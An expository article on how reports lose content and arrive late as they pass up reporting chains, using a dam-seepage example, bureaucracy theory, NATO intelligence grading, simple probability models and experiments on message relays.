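# Information decay and escalation delay in reporting chains when communication links fail

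## How reports travel up a chain, and what a broken link changes

A reporting chain is a sequence of people or offices that pass news of an event to someone with authority to act. Armies, governments and companies depend on these chains because the person who sees an event can rarely do much about it. A link connects two neighbours in the chain, and may be a telephone line, a radio, a messenger, a mailbox or just a duty to report. A relay is a person, office or program that receives a report and passes on its own version. Chains fail through information decay, which is the loss or change of a report's content between the first observer and the final reader, and through escalation delay, which is the time from an event until someone with authority to respond knows of it.

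### A dam, three relays and a dead line

Suppose muddy water starts to seep from the foot of a dam at 04:00. Clear seepage is common, but muddy seepage can mean that the water is carrying away the dam's own soil. The keeper sees it on his round at 06:00, writes it in the dam's log and rings the area office. The area office should ring the county control room, which should ring the duty officer at the ministry, who should ring the director. Only the director can order people out of the valley, but the line between the area office and the control room is down.

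If the clerk at the area office tries the line twice, assumes that somebody else has told the county, and goes back to work, the report is lost. If he sends a driver with a note, who arrives at 08:00, the report is late. If he gets through on a crackling radio and the county hears "some water at the dam" instead of "muddy water, getting faster", the report is altered. A passing lorry driver may also radio the keeper's message to the control room by 06:20, complete and correct. But the officer on duty doesn't know the lorry driver and can't ring the area office to check, so she logs the message as unconfirmed and waits.

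An unconfirmed report is one that someone has received but not yet accepted as a basis for action. To be accepted, it must meet a confirmation rule, the written or unwritten standard for treating a report as true. When a report is lost, late or altered, the control room loses the message, two hours, or the detail about the mud. An officer with an unconfirmed report has all the information on time, but the valley is no safer because no one acts on it yet.

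The dead line took away both the normal route for the report and the normal means of checking a report that came by another route. On an ordinary day, satisfying the confirmation rule takes a two-minute call. With the line down, nobody can satisfy it, and an officer who follows it will wait until someone repairs the cable or the dam fails.

If the lorry driver's note reaches the director at 08:15, the escalation delay is four and a quarter hours, but for the first two of those nobody had seen the water. Those two hours are the recognition lag, the time from the event until the responsible organisation records what happened. If the mayor of the town below hears at 09:00, the notification lag is three hours, measured from that record until the affected outsider learns of the event. Repairing the telephone line would shorten the notification lag but not the recognition lag. If the driver's note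 is marked "unconfirmed", the escalation delay has arguably ended when it reaches the director, even though nobody has started to act.

### Why each level shortens what it hears

Even with every line working, the director wouldn't hear the keeper's own words. Suppose each office in the chain has ten below it. The director then stands above 10,000 dam keepers, and a two-minute call from each would take 333 hours. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumes in his model that decision-makers have limited time, can consider only so many issues at once, and can absorb only so much data about any one of them. *AJP-2.1*, NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures, states that commanders need relevant intelligence in context rather than large amounts of raw material.

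Operations centres often report to those above them through situation reports, which are summaries issued at fixed hours. This takes less attention than continuous reporting, but it delays news. If the control room issues reports at 07:00 and 19:00, news that arrives at 07:05 waits almost twelve hours unless somebody decides it warrants a separate call.

Relays have to summarise, and in doing so they pass on their conclusions without the evidence or its doubts. March and Simon named this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). For example, the keeper reports that he saw muddy water but that fog hid the left bank, and the area office tells the county "minor seepage". Although nobody has lied, the county now has a firm statement based on a partial view, and it can't tell whether the left bank is sound or unchecked. It can recover the doubt only by asking again, which it can't do while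 the line is down.

Relays also filter by self-interest, dropping or softening whatever would hurt them, as when the manager who passed the dam at its last inspection describes the seepage as "within normal limits". Two economists, Gordon Tullock in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Downs in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), gave the idea its standard form. According to Econlib's summary of Tullock, a bureau has no profit figure by which to judge its staff, so supervisors promote people on the basis of flattery, seniority and popularity. That gives subordinates a reason to send up welcome news. Downs adds that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level instead of correcting one another, so those at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

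Downs's argument doesn't require every official to be a careerist. His model includes "climbers", who want promotion, and "conservers", who want to keep what they have, but also officials with real loyalties. An honest advocate of the dams department will still tend to present it well. His 1964 paper states these ideas as hypotheses and offers no data. Direct evidence is hard to get because it requires access to what officials wrote to each other. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) uses messages between a monitoring agency and upper-level officials in China to study how officials distort what they report upwards about citizens' online complaints.

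Reports can also be distorted without any motive. Tullock also described simple copying error, which he called "whispering down the lane". Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes his claim that such error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Against both kinds of distortion, Downs recommends duplicate channels and devices that skip the intermediate levels, which are now often called redundancy. They look wasteful, but they let people at the top check how far the official version has drifted. One such device is a bypass channel, which carries a report to the top without going through every intermediate level. The keeper would have one if the director's number were on a card by the telephone.

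The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's division into units and levels keeps people from seeing what the organisation as a whole knows. This can happen even when the people relaying reports are neither careless nor selfish. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, recounts that in the hours before liftoff, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber seals. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

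The engineers spoke up, so silence can't be the explanation. Psych Safety, in a guide to research on speaking up at work, reads Vaughan as saying that the relevant information never came together in one place and that people already regarded the seal damage as normal. AHRQ PSNet's summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), written for hospital safety staff, also lists knowledge scattered across silos as one of Vaughan's two general causes.

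Challenger is an imperfect example of information failing to assemble. According to the publisher's description of Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), NASA's managers had all the information and were warned against the launch. This fits the theory only if "having" information means that it was held somewhere in the organisation, in pieces nobody had put together. The pressure from NASA could also suggest self-interest, but Vaughan rejects that explanation and calls the decision a mistake, not misconduct. The distinction matters in practice because penalties for hiding bad news might work on the manager who protects his inspection record, but they do nothing where nobody is hiding anything. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan uses Challenger to argue against relying on punishment to keep organisations in line.

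### How intelligence staffs grade a report

Military intelligence has long graded its reports so that readers further up the chain know how far to trust them. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised the system, still called the Admiralty code or the NATO code, around the time of the Second World War. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its content. In the 2003 NATO standard, whose definitions Dragos reproduced on a working-group forum, A is a tried and trusted source, B is one with past successes but some remaining doubt, and C is one that staff have used occasionally and trust to a degree. D is a source that has proved unreliable more often than not, E is one that deserves no confidence, and F is one with no record. The evaluator must judge the letter and number independently. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets a B2.

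Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested how 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the grades. The captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day and estimated the chance that it was true, first for pairs of letter and number grades and then for single grades. The table shows their average estimates for the number grades beside NATO's definitions.

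| Grade | Label | When a report earns it | Average probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | It certainly comes from a different source than the information already held | 93% |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely | 79% |
| 3 | Possibly true | Support is thin, but it fits the target's known behaviour | 61% |
| 4 | Doubtful | It tends to conflict with known behaviour | 38% |
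| 5 | Improbable | It flatly contradicts earlier reports, or departs markedly from known behaviour | 21% |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is nothing to compare it with | not asked |

If a relay reduces these grades to "confirmed" or "unconfirmed", only grade 1 counts as confirmed in the strict sense. "Unconfirmed" then covers everything from an A2, which Samet's captains gave an 86% chance of being true, to an E5, which they gave 14%. The captains gave an E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, a 75% chance, which is lower than the A2's. A reader who acts only on "confirmed" reports will therefore sometimes act on a report that is less likely to be true than one they hold back.

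The reason for the doubt is also lost, and in sudden disasters this may be the worse loss. Under NATO's definitions, the first report of something unprecedented can't get a 1, because there is no earlier information for it to confirm. It gets a 4 or a 5 if it conflicts with an established pattern, and a 6 if there is no pattern to compare it with. If a perfectly reliable keeper reports the first muddy seepage in the dam's history, the report might therefore get an A6. That grade means that a good observer has reported something that can't be checked against earlier information, and the sensible response is to send somebody to look. If the report is labelled only "unconfirmed", the people receiving it can't distinguish it from a prank call.

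A report can be wrongly marked "confirmed" when its apparent confirmations all come from one source. NATO warns of this as circular reporting, in which many offices retransmit a single source's report. If the control room hears of the seepage from the area office and again from the ministry, both messages still come from the same keeper. Grade 1 requires independent confirmation to prevent this mistake, but the control room cannot check for independence if a relay has dropped the source's name.

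The full code is itself imprecise. Samet's captains put "possibly true" anywhere from 40% to 80%, even after he had excluded 12 other respondents for incoherent answers. Most of them also expected a good letter to go with a good number, whatever the manual required. In an earlier Army field exercise that he cites, 74% of the ratings staff gave were B2. When busy people use the code by habit, its 36 combinations shrink to little more than one, so a relay that replaces the rating with "unconfirmed" may discard little useful grading. The relay could still have passed on who saw what, and from where.

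### Broken wires and missing duties

The dead line in the dam example is a physical break, in which a cable, radio or power supply has failed and no message can cross the link. In an organisational break, the equipment still works, but nobody is obliged to pass the report on, or the report goes to a mailbox that its owner doesn't read. NATO's doctrine notes that armed forces often fund the collection of information better than the means of connecting it to users, so dissemination can be the weakest part of the process. This may help explain why organisational breaks persist.

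Physical breaks are often easier to notice than organisational ones. A caller who hears no dialling tone knows that he hasn't got through and can look for a driver. Someone who emails an unread mailbox sees the message leave normally, believes he has done his duty, and stops trying. A timeout, meaning a fixed wait after which a missing report or reply triggers an action, can catch both failures. If the keeper must ring the county every hour, and the county sends a car whenever he doesn't, the car will go out whether the cable was cut or he forgot to call. But someone must be responsible for tracking the time, which is again an organisational matter.

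Real failures often mix physical and organisational breaks. Shellfire cut telephone wires on the Somme in 1916, the atomic bomb silenced Hiroshima in 1945, and Hurricane Katrina knocked out telephones and power in New Orleans in 2005. In each case people further up the chain also had to decide what to make of silence, or of a message they couldn't check. On 11 September 2001 news of the hijackings had to cross from air traffic control to the air defence command, two organisations with separate chains. The two cases from 2026 that involve OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, are organisational. One concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other a breach of a Medicare portal. The known failures were in monitoring, hand-overs between teams and the choice of channel, and neither case involved a cut line.

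## Simple models of loss, delay and silence

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much information a chain loses, how long a report takes to reach the top, and what the people there should infer from silence. Most of the input numbers below are invented, so the results matter less than how they change when a chain gets longer or two links share a weakness.

### How a report fades

Suppose the dam keeper reports only whether the dam is in danger, yes or no. Each relay repeats the answer but reverses it with probability e. If e is 5%, the chance that all five relays repeat it correctly is 0.95^5, or 77%. The answer that reaches the director is right slightly more often, because a second mistake can undo an earlier one.

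To count those cases, define the signal as the chance that the report is right minus the chance that it is wrong. A report that is always right has a signal of 1, and a coin toss has a signal of 0. A relay keeps the signal s with probability 1 − e and reverses it to −s with probability e, which leaves (1 − e)s − es, or (1 − 2e)s. Every further relay multiplies the signal by the same factor, so after L relays:

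signal at the top = (1 − 2e)^L × signal at the start

With e = 0.05 and L = 5, the factor is 0.9^5, or 0.59. If the keeper is always right, the director's version is right about 80% of the time, since (1 + 0.59)/2 ≈ 0.80. After ten relays it is right 67% of the time, and after twenty, 56%.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) prove the same formula for a chain in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. They write mainly about teams of AI programs that send each other messages, but the result requires only a sender, a receiver and a noisy channel. The formula also covers an observer who makes mistakes. If the keeper is right 90% of the time, the signal starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.47 after five relays, so the director's report is right 74% of the time. The formula holds only if no new evidence enters the chain, because a relay who sends somebody to look at the dam can raise the signal again.

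Liu and colleagues show that if the keeper instead reports a number, such as litres per second, and each relay adds an independent random error, the average squared error grows by the same amount at every step. Suppose the keeper's estimate is typically off by 3 litres per second and each relay adds a typical error of 2. After five relays the average squared error is 9 + 5 × 4 = 29, so the typical error is about 5.4 litres per second.

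Neither model supports Tullock's claim, which Econlib quotes, that copying error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain; instead, the signal shrinks exponentially. In the yes/no model, the chance of a wrong report over the first five relays is 5%, 9.5%, 13.6%, 17.2% and 20.5%, and it eventually levels off at 50%.

The yes/no model's main weakness is that it makes false alarms and false reassurance equally likely. Downs expects officials to err towards good news. Suppose each relay turns "danger" into "no danger" 20% of the time and never does the reverse. Then a true warning gets through five relays only 33% of the time, but any warning that arrives is genuine. A director who knows that his staff soften bad news should therefore take a warning very seriously and give much less weight to an all-clear. Real relays also change meaning without reversing it. In an Econlib article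 on experts in large organisations, a teacher recalls describing a blizzard to his Louisiana students as a "hurricane with snow". The students understood how serious the storm was, but somebody who took the phrase literally and passed it on would describe the wrong kind of storm.

Officials also leave things out. If each one passes on half of what he gets, an eighth remains after three relays and 1/64, or 1.6%, after six. The director needs even larger cuts, because he would otherwise face 333 hours of calls from his dam keepers. Halving them at the area office, the county and the ministry would still leave him almost 42 hours. To get down to 20 minutes, each of the three relays has to drop nine calls out of ten. The fraction that survives is therefore a poor measure of how well a chain works. If relays drop calls at random, an urgent warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the director,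 but if they rank calls well, it always reaches him. The halving model leaves out this difference because it treats every item as equally important.

Most hierarchies merge several reports at each level, which can offset the fading. Suppose each office hears from three sources and accepts the majority view. If the sources are independent and each is only slightly better than a coin toss, the majority's signal is 1.5 times as strong as theirs. A 5% rate of copying errors multiplies the signal by 0.9, so each level still strengthens it by a factor of 1.35. Now suppose that all three sources repeat the same view with probability ρ (rho) and are otherwise independent. Liu and colleagues show that the factor becomes 0.9 × (ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ)), which falls below 1 once ρ exceeds 0.78. Extra levels strengthen a weak signal up to a ceiling if ρ is below this threshold, but reduce it to chance if ρ is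 above it. Liu and colleagues checked the threshold in simulations that share the model's assumptions, so it remains unclear whether real offices behave this way.

### Waiting for the next situation report

If a level forwards its reports every T hours, news waits there for between zero and T hours, depending on when it arrives. If news is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, the average wait is T/2. With L such levels, the average total wait is LT/2 and the worst case is LT. Three independent 12-hour cycles therefore delay a report by 18 hours on average and by 36 at worst, though only about one report in 48 waits more than 30 hours.

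But the cycles usually aren't independent, because offices set their deadlines by the clock. Suppose all three levels issue reports at 07:00 and 19:00. If each report takes a few minutes to reach the next level, it just misses that level's deadline, and the average delay is 6 + 12 + 12 = 30 hours. If the levels instead report at 07:00, 07:30 and 08:00, from lowest to highest, and again 12 hours later, the average is 6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 7 hours. Staggered deadlines, such as those of the US operations centre during Hurricane Katrina, can help or hurt depending on their order.

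The model also assumes that every report goes out at the next deadline, however many there are. If a control room can handle 30 calls an hour but gets 40, it falls behind by ten calls every hour. After six hours it has 60 calls waiting, and a new caller waits two hours. *Communication and optimal hierarchical networks*, by Guimerà, Arenas and Díaz-Guilera, studies such congestion in a simulated organisation whose members can each deliver only so many messages at a time. The number of messages in transit stays roughly steady below a critical load but grows without limit above it.

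Guimerà and colleagues estimate that the whole organisation can take z^(3/2)/(z − 1) new messages per time step, where z is the number of subordinates under each manager. For z = 10 this is about 3.5. The number of levels hardly affects the limit, so adding a tier of staff at the bottom adds people who send messages but little capacity to handle them. Giving each manager more subordinates raises the limit if links take no effort to maintain, but when they do, an intermediate number is best. Messages in this model travel between random members, whereas alarms all go upwards, so the figure of 3.5 doesn't apply to a real emergency service. The more useful finding is that a limit exists, since a disaster both raises the number of calls and removes some of the people who answer them.

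Although extra levels carry these costs, McCaul (2026) argues in *The Phases of Hierarchy* that a hierarchy can also be too flat. In his model, a large group repeatedly judges how things are going and votes on a correction. The majority's response to a small error grows as the square root of the group's size. Beyond a critical size, the group overcorrects in one direction, then the other, and keeps swinging. Layers that each pass on only part of the signal damp these swings.

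Each layer also adds a delay. If that delay is fixed and the total exceeds the deadline, nothing reaches the top in time, however strong the signal. Within the deadline, the squared signal strength needed at the bottom to get a given signal to the top grows as a^(−2(L − 1)), where L is the number of layers and a is the fraction each layer passes on. In one of McCaul's examples, 301 people have a deadline of four time steps and each layer passes on 80%. The third layer stops the swings. A fourth can be added without missing the deadline, but not a fifth. Going from three layers to four raises the squared strength needed from 2.4 to 3.8 times that of a single layer.

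He also finds that a deep or slow hierarchy corrects in time only errors large enough to produce a decisive verdict at the bottom. This is a problem for the dam, because a small seep is worth correcting early. However, his results come from mathematics and simulation, and the swings occur only in a group that keeps voting on its own results. A single alarm doesn't involve such repeated voting, so for the dam the deadline matters much more than the danger of too flat a hierarchy.

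### Silence as evidence

When no report arrives, the people higher up still learn something. Suppose that after heavy rain there is a 1% chance that a dam has failed. If it has failed, there is a 90% chance that the flood cut the telephone line. If it hasn't, there is a 5% chance that the line is dead for some other reason. The control room rings the dam and finds the line dead.

In 10,000 such occasions, the dam fails on 100, and the line is dead on 90 of those. The line is also dead on 495 of the other 9,900. So the dam has failed in 90 of the 585 cases where the line is dead, or about 15%. If a second, independent line has the same failure rates, both lines are dead on 81 occasions when the dam fails and about 25 when it doesn't, so the probability of dam failure when both are dead is about 77%. Each dead line multiplies the odds that the dam has failed by 0.90/0.05 = 18.

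The jump from 15% to 77% depends on the lines failing independently. If both run along the same poles, one storm can cut both while the dam is intact. Suppose each line is still dead 5% of the time when the dam is intact, but part of that 5% comes from storms that cut both at once. The table shows the resulting probability that the dam has failed when both lines are dead.

| Chance that a storm has cut both lines | Probability of dam failure when both are dead |
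|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 2.5% | 24% |
| 4% | 17% |

Even a 1% chance of a storm removes much of the benefit of a second line, and at 4% the second line adds almost nothing. A majority vote loses value in the same way when several sources repeat one view.

The control room can do better than the table by looking out of the window. If the sky is clear, the storm explanation drops out, and in the 1% row the probability climbs from 41% to 83%. If there is a storm that would cut both lines anyway, the dead lines say nothing about the dam. But the storm does, because heavy rain is also what makes dams fail. An officer who explains the silence by the weather and relaxes has forgotten that the weather is itself a reason to worry. (The table leaves this out, since it keeps the 1% fixed.)

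The biggest weakness of this calculation is that somebody has to choose the starting probability of 1%. At 0.1%, two independent dead lines give 24% instead of 77%. For a kind of disaster that has never happened before, nobody knows the starting probability to within a factor of ten. Silence also counts as evidence only when somebody had reason to expect a message or tried to get one. If the keeper normally rings once a month, the control room learns almost nothing from a quiet morning.

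### Dead or only slow

The control room can test a telephone line by ringing it, but it has no way to check on a driver carrying a note. Suppose the driver is due at 08:00 and hasn't arrived by 08:30. He may have drowned, or he may be stuck behind a tractor ten minutes away. So far the control room has seen the same thing in both cases, so any rule it follows must treat them alike. If it waits until it is certain, it will wait forever for a driver who has died, but if it gives up at any fixed time, it will sometimes give up on one who is about to arrive.

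Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages between computers can take any length of time and even one computer may crash, no procedure without random choices can guarantee that the computers reach agreement. This is because, as with the driver, the others can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

The proof rules out only a guarantee of agreement, and only where delays have no upper limit. Chandra and Toueg showed in 1996 that the machines can still agree if more than half of them keep working and each has a failure detector, a component that lists the machines it suspects of having crashed. The detector can make mistakes, but it must eventually suspect every crashed machine, and from some point on there must be at least one working machine that no detector suspects. If delays eventually settle below some unknown limit, a simple way to build such a detector is to start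 with a short timeout and lengthen it after every false suspicion.

Suppose the keeper must ring every hour and his calls are late by ten minutes on average, with long delays exponentially rarer than short ones. If the control room waits t minutes before sending a car, each call from a healthy keeper has a probability of e^(−t/10) of causing a false alarm, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. This probability is 37% at 10 minutes, 5% at 30 minutes and 0.25% at 60 minutes. With 24 calls a day and a 30-minute timeout, the control room sends a car unnecessarily about once a day. A 60-minute timeout reduces this to about once in 17 days, but if the keeper has drowned, the car leaves half an hour later.

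Shortening a timeout causes more false alarms but catches real failures sooner, so the right length depends on what the timeout triggers. If the control room only sends a car to check, a false alarm does little harm and the timeout can be short. A timeout based on delays on normal days will produce a burst of false alarms in a crisis, because lines jam when everybody is calling.

### When to act

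How sure does the director have to be before he orders people out of the valley? Let p be the probability that the dam is failing, C the cost of an evacuation that turns out to be a false alarm, and H the harm of doing nothing when the dam does fail. If he acts, his expected loss is (1 − p)C. If he doesn't, it is pH. Acting is better when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

act when p > C/(C + H)

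If the disaster would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A single dead line, at 15%, is well above that, and so is the worst-graded intelligence report, the E5, which Samet's army captains gave a 14% chance of being true. A confirmation rule that requires about 90% makes sense only if a false alarm does about nine times as much harm as the disaster.

Acting at 15% means evacuating the valley needlessly five or six times for every real failure. People will stop leaving after the third or fourth time, which is the best argument against low thresholds. The formula can account for some of this, because lost trust belongs in C and an evacuation that many people ignore averts less harm. If evacuating prevents only half of H, the threshold rises from 5% to 9%, which is still far below "confirmed".

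The director can also wait and check. If a perfectly reliable answer takes an hour, during which he loses the chance to prevent a fraction d of the avertable harm H, waiting reduces the expected loss from a false alarm by (1 − p)C but adds pdH in expected harm. With H = 20C, waiting is better only if d is below about 28% when p is 15%, and only if d is below 1.5% when p is 77%. When muddy water has been running for two hours, a 28% loss in the next hour is quite plausible, and real checks can be wrong or late, which makes waiting less worthwhile.

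The case for waiting depends on how fast the harm grows, which a label like "unconfirmed" doesn't indicate. The formula's weakness is that C and H are hard to put in the same units, especially when H is measured in lives and C falls on the person who gave the order. A director who expects to lose his job over a false alarm, but to share the blame for a flood with everyone else, may have a personal threshold well above 50% even though the threshold for the valley is 5%.

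### Messages that may not arrive

An unreliable link causes a further problem when a response needs two people to act together. In the two generals problem, two armies on opposite hills will win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy in the valley may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn". He won't attack until he knows the message arrived, so the second general sends an acknowledgement. But the second general doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so he wants an acknowledgement in return.

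No exchange of messages, however long, can guarantee a joint attack if any message may be lost. Suppose one did, and take the exchange that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrives, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the last message is lost, because the plan guarantees that both attack together. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

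The result rules out certainty, but not a high probability of success. If each messenger has a 50% chance of getting through, independently of the others, sending ten with the same note gives a 99.9% chance that at least one arrives. The problem also disappears if one side is willing to act alone. Suppose the director wants to open the spillway gates, which would flood the lower road, and the mayor has to close the road first. If each insists on being certain that the other will act, neither does. If the mayor instead closes the road as soon as he gets the message, accepting that this may prove unnecessary, the director can safely open the gates once he receives the mayor's reply. If the reply is lost, the gates stay shut, so the road never floods while it is open. Most alarms need only one message, because the recipient can act usefully without the sender knowing that it arrived.

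So far every link has failed by accident, but a relay can also hold back or change a report on purpose. *Robust Communication on Networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020) shows that a chain can withstand this if and only if the sender and the final reader have either a direct link or two routes with no intermediary in common. If every route passes through the same person, he can stop the message. He can also fake one by behaving as he would if the keeper had reported something else, and the director has no way to tell. The duplicate channels that Downs recommended therefore give no protection against a manager who is part of both.

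If relays can only withhold messages and at most one of them does so, two separate routes are enough, because at least one copy arrives. Lying is harder to handle, because the director may hear "muddy" from one route and "clear" from the other. With three routes he could follow the majority, but Laclau and colleagues allow different relays to lie at different times, so two of the three reports may be wrong.

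The solution requires the keeper to hear what the relays pass on. There is one relay on each route, and the keeper gives both the message at the same time. Each relay then repeats it to the keeper and the director simultaneously, along with a fresh random number. If the keeper hears one relay change the message, he tells the other relay the culprit's name, the time and the culprit's number, and the other relay passes these on to the director. The director accepts a version if both relays give it in the same round. Otherwise he believes a relay who has repeated the same version three times, provided there is no valid complaint against the earliest of the three. A lying relay can't invent a complaint, because he doesn't know the other relay's number. Any detail that only people in the meeting would know, such as the colour of the chairman's tie, can replace the random number.

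This takes six rounds with one relay on each route. In general it takes at most 1 + (n − 3)(2n − 3) rounds, where n is the number of people on the two routes, including the sender and the final reader. The limit is 28 rounds with two relays on each route, and Laclau and colleagues count more than a hundred meetings in their example. With three relays on each route, as on the keeper's normal route to the director, the limit is 66 rounds, or over two hours at two minutes each. The proof also assumes that at most one person misbehaves in any round, and it fails if people can only speak to each other in private. The full procedure would be impractical while a dam was leaking, but a conference call in which the keeper can hear the area office brief the county provides part of the benefit. A direct line from the keeper to the director makes the procedure unnecessary.

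## Experiments on messages passed from one relay to the next

Simple models need an error rate for each relay, and experimenters have tried to measure it by passing a message down a line of people or programs and comparing the final version with the original. Most experiments used short chains and working links, and nothing depended on the message arriving quickly, so they measured information decay much better than escalation delay. Only an archive study of Marine operations in Vietnam includes links that actually failed.

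### Fifteen chains of conversation

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, had people pass on information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, in 15 chains of 7 to 12 people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles on triclosan's benefits and harms, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second discussed it with the third, and so on. Moussaïd and colleagues analysed up to ten positions in each chain. They listed 61 units of information from the transcripts, such as a suspected link with cancer in mice, and tracked each from one conversation to the next.

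In a chain presented as typical, the first person mentioned 30 units. Thirteen reached the second position, and three reached the end, all three distorted. People along the way added seven units, two of which also reached the end. The last message therefore held five units, none of which matched what the first person had said.

Across all 15 chains, units disappeared fastest at the first two positions, probably because the first person had read six articles and couldn't repeat them all, whereas later speakers had less to drop. After that, each unit had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every step. The chances that a unit would change, or that somebody would add a new one, stayed roughly the same along the chain. It made no clear difference whether the unit concerned a side effect, a personal anecdote or a product containing triclosan. The model in which every official passes on half of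 what he gets is therefore about right for the start of the typical chain but overstates the losses after that. Even at 20% a step, though, only about one unit in six survives eight steps.

The chains also diverged, although they all started from the same six articles. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's first message were missing from another chain's first message, and this share rose to 87% by the tenth position. Two reports that come from the same keeper may therefore share hardly any details, which makes circular reporting hard to spot.

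Judgements lasted longer than facts, so people at the end of a chain had an opinion of triclosan but little of the evidence for it, which is an extreme form of uncertainty absorption. Two coders marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth speaker made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. Listeners shifted towards the tone of what they heard (a correlation of 0.55). Speakers who rated triclosan as more dangerous also tended to keep the alarming statements and drop the reassuring ones, but this correlation was weak (0.25), and they gave their ratings after speaking, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just said.

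Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains in which each person shifts the message towards their own view. In a group of like-minded people, a neutral message soon turned into whatever the group already believed. If everybody at the ministry thinks the dam is sound, a balanced report may come out reassuring without anybody deciding to soften it. The simulation matched the experiment reasonably well at ten steps, but its most extreme results come from chains of 50, and nobody has checked it against real chains of that length.

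People in these conversations passed on bad news better than good news, whereas Downs expects officials to err towards good news. Both can be true, because nobody in the chains had made triclosan or approved its sale, so they lost nothing by sounding alarmed, while the manager who passed the dam at its last inspection could lose a great deal by doing so.

### Rank and motive in military staffs

Experiments on motive go back at least to Rosen and Tesser (1970), who studied reluctance to pass on bad news. O'Reilly and Roberts (1974) ran three experiments on how trust and the direction of a message affect filtering. Military staffs are a more realistic setting for studying rank, because everyone knows who outranks whom and the work depends on sharing information.

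Kaplan (1980), in *Information Flow in Battalion Command Groups*, tested 13 US Army command groups as they planned for a computer-simulated battle. Exercise controllers briefed the commander and the operations officer together and every other officer separately. Each briefing contained facts that nobody else in the group had heard. For example, only the logistics officer learned that the speed limit on the open highway was 40 mph. The officers then worked on a plan together for three to four hours and presented it to the company commanders. After about two more hours of preparation, all of them answered 35 multiple-choice questions about those facts.

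The officers recalled 81% of what the controllers had told them directly. When an officer still knew a fact that a colleague needed, the colleague knew it 63% of the time, compared with 37% for facts the colleague didn't need. The staffs were therefore filtering by relevance, as good relays should. But 81% of 63% is 51%, so after a single hand-over, officers working on the same plan didn't know about half of what they needed from each other.

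The questionnaire let officers answer "unknown", and most of their errors were "unknown" answers. But 35% of the errors about facts they needed were wrong answers, compared with 23% for facts they didn't need. Kaplan thinks the officers guessed more when they felt they ought to know. A wrong belief is worse than a missing fact, because an officer who thinks he knows the speed limit has no reason to ask for it.

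Some officers got their information across much better than others. For each officer, the table shows how much colleagues recalled of the information they needed from him, and how much he recalled of what he needed from them.

| Officer | Colleagues recalled from him | He recalled from colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | 76% (joint score with operations) | 68% |
| Operations | 76% (joint score with commander) | 63% |
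| Intelligence | 69% | 51% |
| Air liaison | 60% | 62% |
| Fire support | 47% | 74% |
| Personnel | 45% | 52% |
| Logistics | 45% | 67% |

Rank may partly explain the scores, since the commander and the operations officer had the highest ranks and the best scores. But the others were usually all captains, and their scores still ranged from 45% to 69%. Kaplan explains much of this range by relevance, since intelligence mattered more in the exercise than personnel matters or supplies that nobody had to deliver. Relevance doesn't explain the fire support officer's score, because his information was important and colleagues missed more than half of it. Kaplan suggests this was because he was an outsider, assigned to the group only for the exercise, but the air liaison officer was too, and he scored higher.

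Commanders who got more of their own information across received less from their staffs (a correlation of −0.68). Kaplan reports that a few commanders interrupted and corrected their officers, which may have discouraged the officers from telling them things. This explanation is plausible, but he tested 22 correlations, most on only 13 groups, and about one would look significant by chance.

The test also came hours after the briefings, so it can't distinguish officers who never heard a fact from those who heard it and forgot. It covered only the planning stage, when there was no simulated shelling and every line worked.

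*Empirical Analysis of Systematic Communication Errors* (Born, 1981) is a master's thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School on Marine operations in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Born, a Marine captain, drew a random sample of more than 150 after-action reports and searched the failed operations for recurring communication errors, which he sorted into eight types. The thesis is an archive study, so it has no control group and no measured rate of information loss.

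Some breaks were physical. Many patrols lost radio contact with their supporting unit after entering thick vegetation, and returned to base because standing procedure told them to. Born argues that many could have moved a short distance and carried on, since dense foliage absorbs radio waves. The procedure treated a local dead spot as a lost link. An order to move and try again before turning back would have required little effort.

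Other errors caused delays even when the radios worked. Platoon and company commanders often reported contact with the enemy late or not at all, because they were busy directing the fight. Headquarters controlled the artillery, medical helicopters and supplies they needed, so help might also come late or not at all. The Marine command in Vietnam recommended training somebody else to talk to headquarters. In fire support, staff followed the confirmation rule correctly, but safety checks and permission to fire sometimes took so long that the target had gone.

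Fire missions also failed because one unit lacked the sheet it needed to decode another's messages. Born found this problem between different kinds of unit, such as a reconnaissance patrol and an artillery battery, but not within a battalion.

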